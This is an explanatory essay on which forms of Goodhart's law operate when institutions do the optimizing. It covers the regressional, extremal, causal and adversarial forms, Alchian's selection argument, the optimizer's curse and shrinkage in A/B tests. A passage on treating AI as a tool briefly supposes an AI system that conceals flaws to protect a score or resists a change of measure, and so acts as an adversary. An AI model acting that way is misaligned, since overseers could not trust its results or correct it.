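# Which forms of Goodhart's law operate when institutions, not AI agents, do the optimizing

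## What does Goodhart's law say, and what are its four forms?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable indicator of what it stands for once people use it to guide decisions. If a ministry judges schools by exam results, the results may rise for years while reflecting pupils' knowledge less and less. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Writers have since applied it to education, hospital management, public spending and machine learning, and the name now covers several different failures. Some involve cheating, but others would happen even if everyone were honest, and it is less obvious whether those require anyone to be pursuing a goal.

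### Goodhart's sentence and the popular one

In 1975, Goodhart wrote for a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He had in mind central banks that used a measure of the money supply to guide policy, only for its relation to the wider economy to break down. He did not intend the remark as a theory. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) called it a "jocular footnote" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on it.

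In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains why such regularities collapse. People under a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also want to show that they hit their targets, so they may alter what they do, or hold back when they notice manipulation, to claim success.

Most people know the law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the auditing of British universities. She adapted it from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which says "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

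The two versions are close but differ in several ways. Goodhart's is about a regularity, meaning a relation between two quantities that was observed before anyone put pressure on it, while Strathern's is about how good a single measure is. Goodhart's cause is pressure for control, which an authority can apply without setting anyone a test, whereas a "target" suggests people who are accountable for hitting it. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", while Hoskin and Strathern allow no exceptions. His sentence doesn't mention cheating either. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, point out that the word "gaming" does not appear in it, and that the term became common in economics and public administration only in the early 2000s.

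An example from Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, shows how a regularity can collapse without anyone cheating. Couples buy wedding rings some weeks before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in April would predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants slower population growth notices this and restricts the sale of rings. Couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying, so the births would probably happen anyway. The original correlation was real, but it depended on customs and institutions in place when the data were collected, and Steele takes this dependence to be the point of the law.

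He also compares it with the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Lucas allowed that forecasters could solve this problem by building people's reactions into the model. Goodhart's sentence includes no such solution, and Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the case for effect.

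Social scientists have a parallel principle, Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. In his example of school testing, scores that become the goal of teaching lose their value as indicators, and the teaching also suffers. Goodhart's sentence covers only the statistical relation, not this second harm. A version of Campbell's paper dates from May 1974, so either man could claim to have come first.

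### The four forms

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers "at least" four distinct mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined the four more formally and divided some of them further.

Their definitions use a few basic terms. The *goal* is what an institution or the people it serves actually want, such as healthy patients for a health service. The *proxy*, or "measure", is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the length of a waiting list. The *institution* is the firm, agency or market body that sets the proxy (Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "regulator"). *Optimization* covers two ways of using a proxy. *Selection* means choosing among existing options by their proxy score without changing them, as a university does when it admits every applicant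 above a cut-off. *Intervention* means changing the world so that the proxy rises, as a school does when it coaches pupils for the exam.

Garrabrant illustrates all four forms with basketball. Tall people play better on average, and height is much easier to measure than skill. A scout who cannot watch everyone play might therefore use height as a proxy for skill.

In the *regressional* form, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. If a scout ranks basketball recruits by height, some at the top of the list will be both gifted and tall, but many will only be tall. In Garrabrant's example, the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. The scout is not wrong to use height, because tall recruits still beat short ones on average, but they play less well than their height suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form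 as unavoidable, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scorers.

The *extremal* form concerns proxy values so high that the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ (2.72 metres). He grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The rule the scout learned from people between five and seven feet tall did not apply to him. Noise alone would only reduce a taller candidate's expected advantage, but in the extremal form the taller candidate can be the worse bet, so a scout who searches harder for height can end up with a weaker team.

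For the *causal* form, Garrabrant reverses the example, making height the goal and basketball skill the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball skill is correlated with height and takes up basketball. Practice improves their skill but does not make them taller. With height as the proxy again, a coach would make the same error by issuing thick-soled shoes, which raise the team's measured height but do not improve its play. Height and skill are correlated in the population because being tall helps a person play well, but in both cases someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal.

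Garrabrant's test for the causal form is whether the problem disappears when one only picks cases where the proxy is already high. A scout who recruits people who are already tall may still encounter noise or an extreme case such as Wadlow, but never the problem of the shoes. Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal form somewhat more broadly, as any case in which the institution's own action changes the relation between proxy and goal. They stress that this can happen even to an institution that correctly understood the relation beforehand.

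Manheim and Garrabrant define the *adversarial* form as one in which an agent whose goals differ from the institution's causes the collapse. Once people know that the scout relies on height, those who want a place on the team have a reason to appear tall, whether or not they can play. In Garrabrant's example, they might lie about their height. The definition includes cases where the institution created the agent's motive by rewarding a good score.

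The lie and the thick-soled shoes both raise the number in the scout's records without changing anything else. They differ in who raised the number and why.

### What the taxonomy is for

Manheim and Garrabrant intended their categories for economic regulation and public policy as much as for machine learning and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals. The central actor in their paper could be a licensing office, since it cannot observe the goal directly and instead sets a threshold on the proxy and permits whatever scores above it. Several of their examples are also institutional, including a teacher who alters grades, which makes them useless as evidence of learning.

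They also write that how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how much power somebody directs at optimizing the proxy, and for this reason they consider the subject especially critical for AI. They state this as a premise, without data, and the definitions alone do not imply that all four forms get worse in the same way. For instance, more searching makes the regressional shortfall larger, but it need not make the chosen option worse.

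### Objections to the taxonomy

A reply on the same forum, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, raised three complaints, the most substantial being that the regressional form is not Goodhart's law. Suppose that taller players are better on average at every height, and that nobody fakes their height. Choosing by height will still miss some of the best players. But height was an imperfect measure before the scout adopted it, and it is no worse among the very tall, so it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. The critic grants that the correlation between two variables usually weakens within a narrow slice of the range, but he doubts that Garrabrant meant this. He would rather keep the name for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect proxy.

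This seems right as history. Steele's reading of the law, which stresses regularities that depend on institutions, supports it. Garrabrant names the adversarial form as the main mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell discussed, because neither man had defined his terms formally. The regressional form is still useful as a baseline. A company that hires the highest scorers on a test and finds them disappointing should estimate how much disappointment noise alone would have produced before it accuses the applicants of gaming the test.

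The critic also argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. One of his examples is a tax that takes 10 percent of incomes up to a threshold and 15 percent of incomes above it, which gives people near the threshold a bad incentive even if the schedule works well elsewhere. Another is the bonuses at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, which rewarded executives for reporting higher earnings and led them to inflate the accounts. The category includes both, although the taxpayers respond openly to a badly drawn rule and the executives falsified the number itself. The critic would split it largely along the lines of principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies what happens when one party delegates work to another with its own interests. But he calls his own attempt "very half-baked" and does not settle on a replacement.

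The critic's remaining complaint is that the forms are not defined consistently. The regressional and extremal forms, and perhaps the causal one, have statistical definitions, whereas the definition of the adversarial form refers to agents. Categories defined in such different terms may overlap or leave gaps, and it is hard to prove that they do neither. The critic mostly accepts this, since he doubts that any single formalism could capture the whole phenomenon.

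The four forms overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents can produce Goodhart effects through any of the earlier forms, since an adversary can add noise, push a proxy to an extreme, or tamper with its causes. Manheim goes further in his response to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, where he argues that every failure involving several agents is at bottom one that a single agent could suffer, set off by clashing goals or poor coordination. On that view, the adversarial form describes who made the proxy fail rather than a fourth way for it to fail.

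This untidiness is useful for studying institutions because it lets us ask separately how a proxy diverged from the goal and whether somebody with other goals caused that. The popular wording of the law doesn't distinguish these questions, which encourages people to look for a cheat behind every misleading number. Different causes also need different remedies. Keeping a metric secret may stop employees from gaming it, as Garrabrant suggests, but it doesn't reduce noise.

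Manheim and Garrabrant describe a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relation between a proxy and a goal "which the optimizer intends", so somebody must have a goal. But a committee, a market or a computer program can generate options and compare their scores without having a stake in the outcome. The definitions don't settle which of the four forms require the thing doing the optimizing to have goals, or whose goals they must be. They also leave open what happens to the extremal form if the goals stay with firms and agencies while the search grows stronger and pushes the proxy further beyond its ordinary range.

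## Can a measure be optimized by something that has no goals?

A social media company may want to entertain its users. It cannot observe entertainment directly, so it counts clicks and time spent on the platform, and a program promotes the videos that score highest. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) lists this among more than twenty settings where a proxy can drift away from its goal. The goal could belong to the company, which chose the proxy; to the program, which is a *search process* (whatever generates options or compares them by their proxy score); or to the videos, which are the *measured parties* (the people, firms or things that receive a score).

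Whether Goodhart's law needs a goal-directed optimizer depends on which part of the process one means: the institution, the program that does the selecting, or the parties being measured. Suppose a company's program selects videos by clicks. Someone on the company's side must care about entertainment, or something else that clicks are supposed to indicate, for a flood of dull but clickable videos to count as a failure. The program needs no goal, since it only has to compare numbers. Whether the measured parties need goals depends on the form of the law. Only the adversarial form requires, by definition, an agent with different goals, such as a person who uploads a video and cheats to get clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional and extremal forms need selection pressure but no intervention by the institution, and their definitions of these forms don't mention the goals of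 whatever is selected.

### Optimization by chance and by survival

The simplest search process picks the highest of *n* random draws. Suppose scores on an aptitude test follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A clerk draws test-takers' files at random from a very large pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If the clerk draws only one file, its score will be 100 on average. The best of 10 will average about 123, the best of 100 about 138, and the best of 1,000 about 149.

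A computer could do the clerk's job by replacing the file in hand whenever the next one scores higher. This procedure has no goal, but its *optimization strength*, meaning how far it moves the proxy beyond its ordinary range, increases with the number of files. A common convention counts choosing the best of *n* options as log₂(*n*) bits, so choosing the best of 1,000 files counts as about ten bits, and doubling the number of files adds one bit. The figure is the same whether or not the person choosing wants the best candidate.

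An older argument from economics doesn't require anyone to decide that high scores are worth keeping. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) addressed a problem with the textbook assumption that firms maximize profits. When the future is uncertain, each course of action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One plan might offer a higher average profit but also a greater risk of large losses, and the instruction to maximize profits doesn't tell a manager whether to choose it. Alchian looked instead at which firms survive. Whatever their owners intended, firms that make profits stay in business while those that make losses disappear.

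Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might call them wise or foresighted, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some stranded travellers can start again and the pattern of traffic changes, even though no traveller has changed course. Alchian called this kind of selection adoption by the environment, to distinguish it from adaptation by the travellers.

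The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Even if every employer told a survey that higher wages had no effect on how many people they hired, firms that already used less labour relative to machinery would now have lower costs than their rivals, and more of them would survive. The average firm would end up using less labour, even if no firm had decided to. Alchian concluded that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary" for this kind of result. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as showing how economists can make useful predictions about firms that cannot operate as rational profit maximizers.

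Alchian believed that real firms have purposes, but he removed purpose from his model to see how much chance and survival could explain, and then put some of it back. Firms that cannot work out the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or advertising policy. Some copy badly and acquire a new feature by accident, and if it happens to be profitable, others copy it. These imitators want to make money, but none of them needs to know which practice makes a firm profitable.

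Profit is the criterion of survival in Alchian's paper, which is not about proxies. John and colleagues treat profit as a proxy for people's welfare, one that can diverge from welfare when, for example, prices leave out the cost of environmental damage. Together, the two arguments imply that a market could favour practices that raise profit and lower welfare, even if no firm knew that its practices had these effects.

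However, survival is a weaker form of selection than picking the best of *n*. A firm needs only positive profits, and as Alchian notes, the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. His criterion works like the threshold in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, where every option above the threshold may stay. A threshold applied once can only remove options, so it cannot produce a score higher than the best one already present. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention evolutionary selection as an important case, in which each generation of options derives from the survivors of the previous one. Imperfect copying among firms works the same way, and over many rounds it can push a proxy well past its original range.

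### Proxy failure without intention

John and colleagues argue that the same phenomenon, which they call proxy failure, occurs in brains, markets and animal mating. They use "goal" and "proxy" in the usual senses. Their *regulator* corresponds to the institution but can be any entity that pursues an apparent goal by rewarding or selecting others. Their *agents* are the measured parties, which need not be conscious "or even active in any sense" as long as they have more than one way to produce the proxy. They treat the search process as part of the regulator's feedback and have no separate word for it.

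In one of their examples, everyone involved has goals. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi feared a plague outbreak and paid for dead rats, then for rat tails at one cent each. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

In another example, nobody intends to exploit the measure. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns must crawl to a teat or die. An observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test in which speed stands in for the quality of the offspring. A weaker infant whose growth went into its forearms can beat a healthier one that developed evenly. Infants with strong forearms won more often and passed on the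 trait, so marsupials are now born with exceptionally strong forearms.

The authors propose that two conditions are enough to create a pressure towards proxy failure:

- Feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, through either reward or selection.
- The system is complex enough to contain many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

Schools show how the conditions combine. Good teaching raises pupils' knowledge and their test scores. Coaching in exam technique raises scores with little effect on knowledge, and reading for pleasure may add knowledge that the test doesn't measure. A ministry that rewards scores hopes for more good teaching. But if raising scores through coaching takes less effort, the reward will tend to shift effort towards coaching, and some of that effort may be taken from reading. The same shift could happen without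 any teacher responding to the reward, if the ministry closed low-scoring schools and the ones that happened to coach stayed open.

The authors therefore claim that proxy failure requires neither intention nor awareness. They write that even if the agents are passive and the exploration is random, the system will "sooner or later" find whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, regardless of its effect on the goal. They also suggest that passive selection may often describe social cases better than devious behaviour, and cite a model in which poor research methods spread through science without anyone intending it.

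The argument is persuasive about what can happen, but "sooner or later" could mean a very long time. Suppose that one option in 10,000 raises the proxy sharply without helping the goal. A random search through 100 options has about a 1 percent chance of finding such an option, while a search through 100,000 will almost certainly find one. A person who wants the reward and understands the rule may find one in an afternoon. This kind of failure therefore does not require the measured parties to have goals, but it can happen much sooner when they do.

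The paper describes a pressure towards failure, which other forces, such as competition between institutions, may hold in check. It acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested its hypothesis that greater complexity makes the proxy and the goal less likely to coincide, and that it is unclear what a formal model of its general mechanism would look like.

The paper's claim is narrower than it may appear, because it drops intention and awareness but still requires a goal. The regulator must have at least an "apparent" goal, and the paper attributes goals to peahens and markets because both behave *as if* they had them. Biologists often reason this way, and it helps explain behaviour. However, if an as-if goal counts as a goal, almost anything that optimizes has one, including the instruction to keep the higher file. The answer to whether a measure can be optimized without goals would then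 be no, almost by definition. A stricter sense is more useful for institutions, in which something has a goal if it has a stake in the outcome and would act to bring it about, beyond carrying out a comparison somebody gave it. The clerk's employer may have a goal in this sense, but the file-sorting instruction doesn't.

### Is selection without foresight the same process?

In one of the twenty commentaries published with John and colleagues' article, the theoretical biologist Jonathan Bartlett objects that it equates purposeful choice with blind selection, which he says work differently. A person can choose an action for its later benefits, whereas natural selection eliminates anything that does not work now, even if it could lead to something that would. Bartlett adds that selection can only remove bad proxies or reward good ones that already exist, so something else has to create them.

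In their reply, the authors deny equating the two processes. They claim only a "functional equivalence", meaning that both processes amplify some actions or traits according to their consequences, and they say this explains why proxies fail in both domains. Another commentator attributes proxy failure to agents being more sophisticated than their regulators. The authors answer that agents need no sophistication, and they cite their cases from ecology and machine learning as evidence.

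The reply adequately supports the claim that proxy failure can happen without intention, but Bartlett's distinction still matters for how far a search can get. Alchian makes a similar point with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upwards, it can reach the top of one rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to climb down. A firm that drops every practice that does not pay at once can get stuck in the same way. A fraudster who spends two years building a good reputation in order to exploit it later avoids this limit by planning ahead.

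Bartlett also argues that selection does not create proxies, which makes the institution's role relevant again. The authors concede in their reply that people construct almost all the rules of market selection, which makes them in a sense "purely intentional". Even where the search is blind and the measured parties are passive, people have usually decided what counts as a good score.

### Do institutions have goals?

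Saying that an institution optimizes a measure assumes that the institution can want something, which many people doubt. Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organized groups are agents, by which they mean systems that represent their surroundings, have motivations, and act on both. Their main evidence is that a group's views can differ from those of its members.

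Suppose a three-member hospital board must decide whether to open a new ward, and all three agree that they should do so only if the ward is both needed and affordable. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is needed but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but not needed. A majority thinks the ward is needed and a majority thinks it is affordable, but only one member would open it. To be consistent, the board must overrule the majority on at least one of these questions. It could, for example, accept the majority votes on need and cost and open a ward that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit infer that one cannot work out such a group's attitude on each question from its members' attitudes on that question alone, and that it makes sense to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

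In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March started from the opposite premise, that people have goals and collectivities do not. On their account, a firm's apparent goal is the result of bargaining among managers, workers, shareholders and others. The bargain may contain conflicting demands, and the firm may cope by attending to them at different times. A sceptic of this kind can accept everything in the hospital example. The ward opened because the members adopted a voting rule and the rule produced that decision, so there is no need to suppose that the board wanted it.

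Goodhart's law can be applied to institutions without settling this dispute, because the people whom an institution serves or affects can supply the standard of failure. John and colleagues argue similarly in their reply. They reject the idea that a system has one "correct" goal, and hold that a claim of proxy failure always depends on whom one names as the regulator and what goal one assigns to it. A company that profits from an addictive product succeeds by the standard of profit, but they suggest that profit should give way to the goals of individual people, who may not want to be manipulated into an addiction.

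If institutions have no goals of their own, a claim that a measure failed must specify for whom. John and colleagues mention a large bank that rewarded its branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon found that it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches. The measure had failed for the shareholders, though it may have worked very well for the customers. The adversarial form also becomes harder to identify, since its definition refers to an agent whose goals differ from the institution's. If the institution is only a bargain among people with different aims, it may be unclear who is exploiting the measure and who is merely pursuing their part of the bargain.

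The statistical part of the argument holds even if institutions have no goals. Whether click counts track users' enjoyment among the most-clicked videos does not depend on whether the company is an agent, a bargain or a legal fiction. The argument only requires specifying a quantity that somebody cares about, such as users' enjoyment.

### Treating AI as a tool

When AI is treated as a tool, it is only part of the search process. It generates, scores and selects options, but has no goals. A hospital might ask a program for the staff rota with the shortest recorded waiting times. The program produces a million rotas, estimates the waiting time under each, and returns the one with the lowest estimate. It is like the clerk with the pile of files, except that it also writes the files.

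That difference makes the program more powerful than Alchian's market, which can only select from what firms have tried. The program can score a rota that no hospital has ever used, and it can choose one with a poor first week if the month as a whole is better. It chooses by predicted results but has no stake in whether they happen, so it looks ahead without the purpose that Bartlett associates with doing so.

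Under this assumption, the program does not care whether the hospital adopts its rota, conceal a flaw to protect the rota's score, or resist when the managers replace waiting times with another measure. If the clock starts when a patient reaches the reception desk, the best-scoring rota might leave patients waiting in ambulances outside. A manager who proposed this might be gaming the measure, whereas the program has only found a rota that scores well on the proxy without serving the goal. Explaining the bad result requires looking at the proxy, the range of options the program searched, and the people who set the task and acted on the answer.

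The absence of goals in the AI system is a stipulation, not a finding about existing AI systems. A system that pursued its own goals would fall outside this stipulation and could itself be an adversary. The stipulation isolates how a stronger search affects a proxy when all the goals belong to people and their institutions.

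## Does choosing by a noisy measure mislead when nobody is gaming it?

The clerk who kept the best of 100 files ended up, on average, with a test score of about 138. The person behind that file is probably less able than the score suggests. Scores depend partly on ability and partly on luck, such as a good night's sleep or a correct guess, and whoever comes top of 100 has usually had some of both. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the top scorer's ability averages about 119 on the same scale. The score therefore overstates the winner's ability even though nobody cheated, but the clerk still chose the right file, since a random one would have averaged 100.

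### How large the shortfall is

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as M = G + noise, where M is the proxy score, G is the value of the goal, and the noise is a normally distributed random error. Suppose that G is also normally distributed, that the noise is independent of it, and that each has an average of zero and a variance of 1. If an option scores 4, G and the noise each contribute 2 on average, because they have the same distribution. The same argument works for any score, so the expected goal value is half the score.

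When the goal and the noise have different variances, the expected goal value is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. If the goal had a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3, that share would be a quarter, and an option scoring 4 would have a goal value of 1 on average.

To see what happens as the search gets stronger, return to equal variances. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average. The winner therefore scores about 3.55 and delivers half of that, about 1.77. The same calculation for other numbers of options gives:

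| Options compared | Optimization strength (bits) | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Choosing from a million options instead of 100 nearly doubles the overestimate, from 1.77 to 3.44, but the chosen option's goal value rises by the same amount. Anyone who takes the score literally therefore makes a worse forecast but gets a better result. This may not hold if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve.

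In this model, the highest scorer is always the best choice for someone who sees only the scores, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* also points out. An option scoring 3.0 has an expected goal value of 1.5, and one scoring 2.9 has an expected goal value of 1.45. The highest scorer often won't be the best option, though. Someone who could observe the goal directly would get 2.51 from the same 100 options, rather than 1.77.

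The derivation needs only two distributions and a rule that keeps high scores. The rule can be a survival threshold instead of a contest for first place. If everything scoring above 2 survives, the survivors have an average score of 2.64 and an average of 1.32 on G, the quantity that somebody cares about, which is again half the score. The model doesn't include anyone's intentions, and a goal enters it only through G.

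### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the recommended option tends to be too high. Suppose an executive chooses among three projects that are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the executive overestimates the chosen project's value by 0.85 on average.

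Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment, because the executive then picks the best project more often. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed an error in their simulation and reported a smaller reduction than the original article. When the projects' true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the executive picks the best project 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

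The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses this distinction as an identity. In the model with 100 options, the winner's score exceeds its own goal value by 1.77 and the goal value of the best available option by 1.04. The difference, 0.73, is the *regret*, which is what the institution loses by not choosing the best option. An institution can correct its estimate of the winner without reducing its regret, since regret depends only on which option it picked. In the paper's simulations, picking the highest scorer without any correction did well at keeping regret low.

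However, an inflated estimate can cause a bad decision when an institution is deciding whether to act at all. If the highest-scoring of 100 projects scores 3.55 and costs 2.5 to carry out, it appears to make a profit of about 1 but on average loses about 0.7, so the institution should not go ahead with it, even though it was the right one to pick from the 100.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand, and then choosing. This pulls high estimates down towards the average, an adjustment statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the model, it halves every score, so the forecast for the best of 100 drops from 3.55 to 1.77. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order.

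When some estimates are noisier than others, however, the highest scorer may be the wrong choice. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, one of the losing actions will have the highest estimate.

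Shrinkage can prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose true values again have an average of zero and a variance of 1. One project scores 2 in a careful study with a noise variance of 0.25, and another scores 4 in a rough guess with a noise variance of 3. The first score shrinks to 1.6 and the second to 1.0, so the first project is the better choice despite its lower original score.

This works only if the analyst knows roughly how good the options are in general and how noisy each estimate is. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), which popularized Smith and Winkler's argument, objected that it isn't obvious what prior expectation to use. According to Arbital, if the prior or the assumed noise is wrong in places, a search through very many options will tend to find those places. An institution choosing a once-in-a-decade investment may have little evidence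 about either quantity, whereas one that makes thousands of similar choices can estimate both from its own records.

### Inflated winners in online experiments

Large technology companies are in this second position. They constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, and they launch the versions that do best. A company is more likely to launch a feature when the test has overestimated its effect, so the measured gains of launched features add up to more than the company will receive. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, shows mathematically that shrinkage removes this bias on average if the company's prior beliefs are correct.

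Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested shrinkage on 167 experiments at Meta. For each one, Meta had later tested the same change again on a new sample, so the researchers could check how well the first result predicted the second. Taking the first result at face value gave an average error of 1.280 thousandths. Shrinking all results towards the average by a common rule reduced this to 1.121, but it shrank some real successes too much. A method that shrinks unusually large effects less reduced the error to 1.012, about 21 percent below the face-value error.

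These figures count errors in both directions, so they don't show how much of the face-value error was inflation. The repeat experiments were noisy too, so even a perfect estimate of the true effect would have missed their results by some amount. The paper was also written by Meta employees testing their own method. Still, the result fits the model, since the company could predict the repeat experiments better by discounting the original results than by taking them at face value.

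### The best of 27 on a public ranking

Inflation causes a different problem when outsiders see only the winner. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred.

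"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports finding 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena's main ranking between January and March 2025, before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The researchers couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so the count shows that Meta had an opportunity to pick a lucky score but not how much it gained.

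In the model, if 27 variants are equally good and differ only by noise, the best score will be about 2 standard deviations of noise above the true value. To see how large the noise is, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is not surprising. The best of 27 copies would then score about 20 points too high.

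Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In their summary of findings, testing 10 variants gains about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 gains about 50. Part of either gain would be real improvement, because the simulated variants differ in quality. Actual variants do too, so a company that tests 27 versions and releases the best will usually release a better model than if it had tested one. As visitors keep voting after publication, the new votes should also dilute the effect of lucky early votes.

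The company has therefore chosen sensibly, but readers of the ranking are misled. They compare the best of 27 scores with a rival's only score, without knowing how many tries each company had. Suppose the 27 variants are equally good and the rival's model is better by one standard deviation of noise. Measured in standard deviations above the variants' true quality, the rival's score will average about 1 and the published variant's about 2, so the worse model will usually rank higher. Choosing the highest scorer fails the reader here even though every vote is honest and every model faces the same amount of noise.

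Singh and colleagues call the practice a way of gaming the ranking. Some companies may have intended that, but the inflation doesn't depend on intent. A laboratory that only wanted to find its best model would publish an equally inflated score if it followed the same procedure. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every variant's score, which would show readers how many tries a company had. They also recommend limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, which would reduce the inflation. If three variants are equally good, the best score among them is on average only 0.85 standard deviations too high.

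### Better measures and second measures

An institution can reduce the regressional shortfall by using a proxy that is more closely correlated with the goal. For example, averaging four independent tests, each with a noise variance of 1, reduces the noise variance to 0.25. The top-scoring option out of 100 then has a score of 2.80 and a goal value of 2.24, compared with 3.55 and 1.77 for a single test. With the single test, the institution would have to search through about 800 options to reach a goal value of 2.24. When options are expensive to produce, better measurement may therefore be the cheaper way to improve the outcome.

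*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests another remedy for institutions that need an accurate estimate of what they have chosen: choose by one proxy, then evaluate the winner by a second whose errors are independent of the first's. In the model, the best of 100 scores 3.55 on the first measure but only 1.77 on the second. The second score is correct on average because the luck that helped the winner on the first measure doesn't affect it.

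*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix used this approach to find which rule for picking winners would have produced the largest total gain across 123 past A/B tests. Adding up the winners' measured gains would have inflated the total, and including more tests would not have helped, because the bias shrinks only as each test includes more users. Chou and colleagues instead divided each test's users into groups, picked a winner using all the groups but one, and measured its gain in the group left out, repeating this for each group. The method slightly underestimates a rule's value because each choice relies on fewer users than the company would really have.

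By this estimate, a new rule would have increased the total gain by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted it. The figure comes from past tests, not from results after the change. Splitting the users removes only the errors that differ between groups. If a company measures enjoyment by clicks, and a misleading headline attracts clicks in every group, the second measurement will be wrong in the same way as the first. If managers reject winners that do badly on the second measurement and keep trying until one does well, they are selecting on its noise too, and they will need a third measurement to find out how good their choice is.

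## What goes wrong when an institution acts on the measure instead of choosing by it?

When an institution acts to raise a measure, the measure can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to track. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a company, instead of choosing the best-scoring of 100 existing features, takes an ordinary feature and changes it until its score rises. The score might rise because users enjoy the feature more, or for an unrelated reason, such as a larger button that people press by accident. Past data on scores and enjoyment can't show which, because nobody was trying to raise the scores when the company collected the data.

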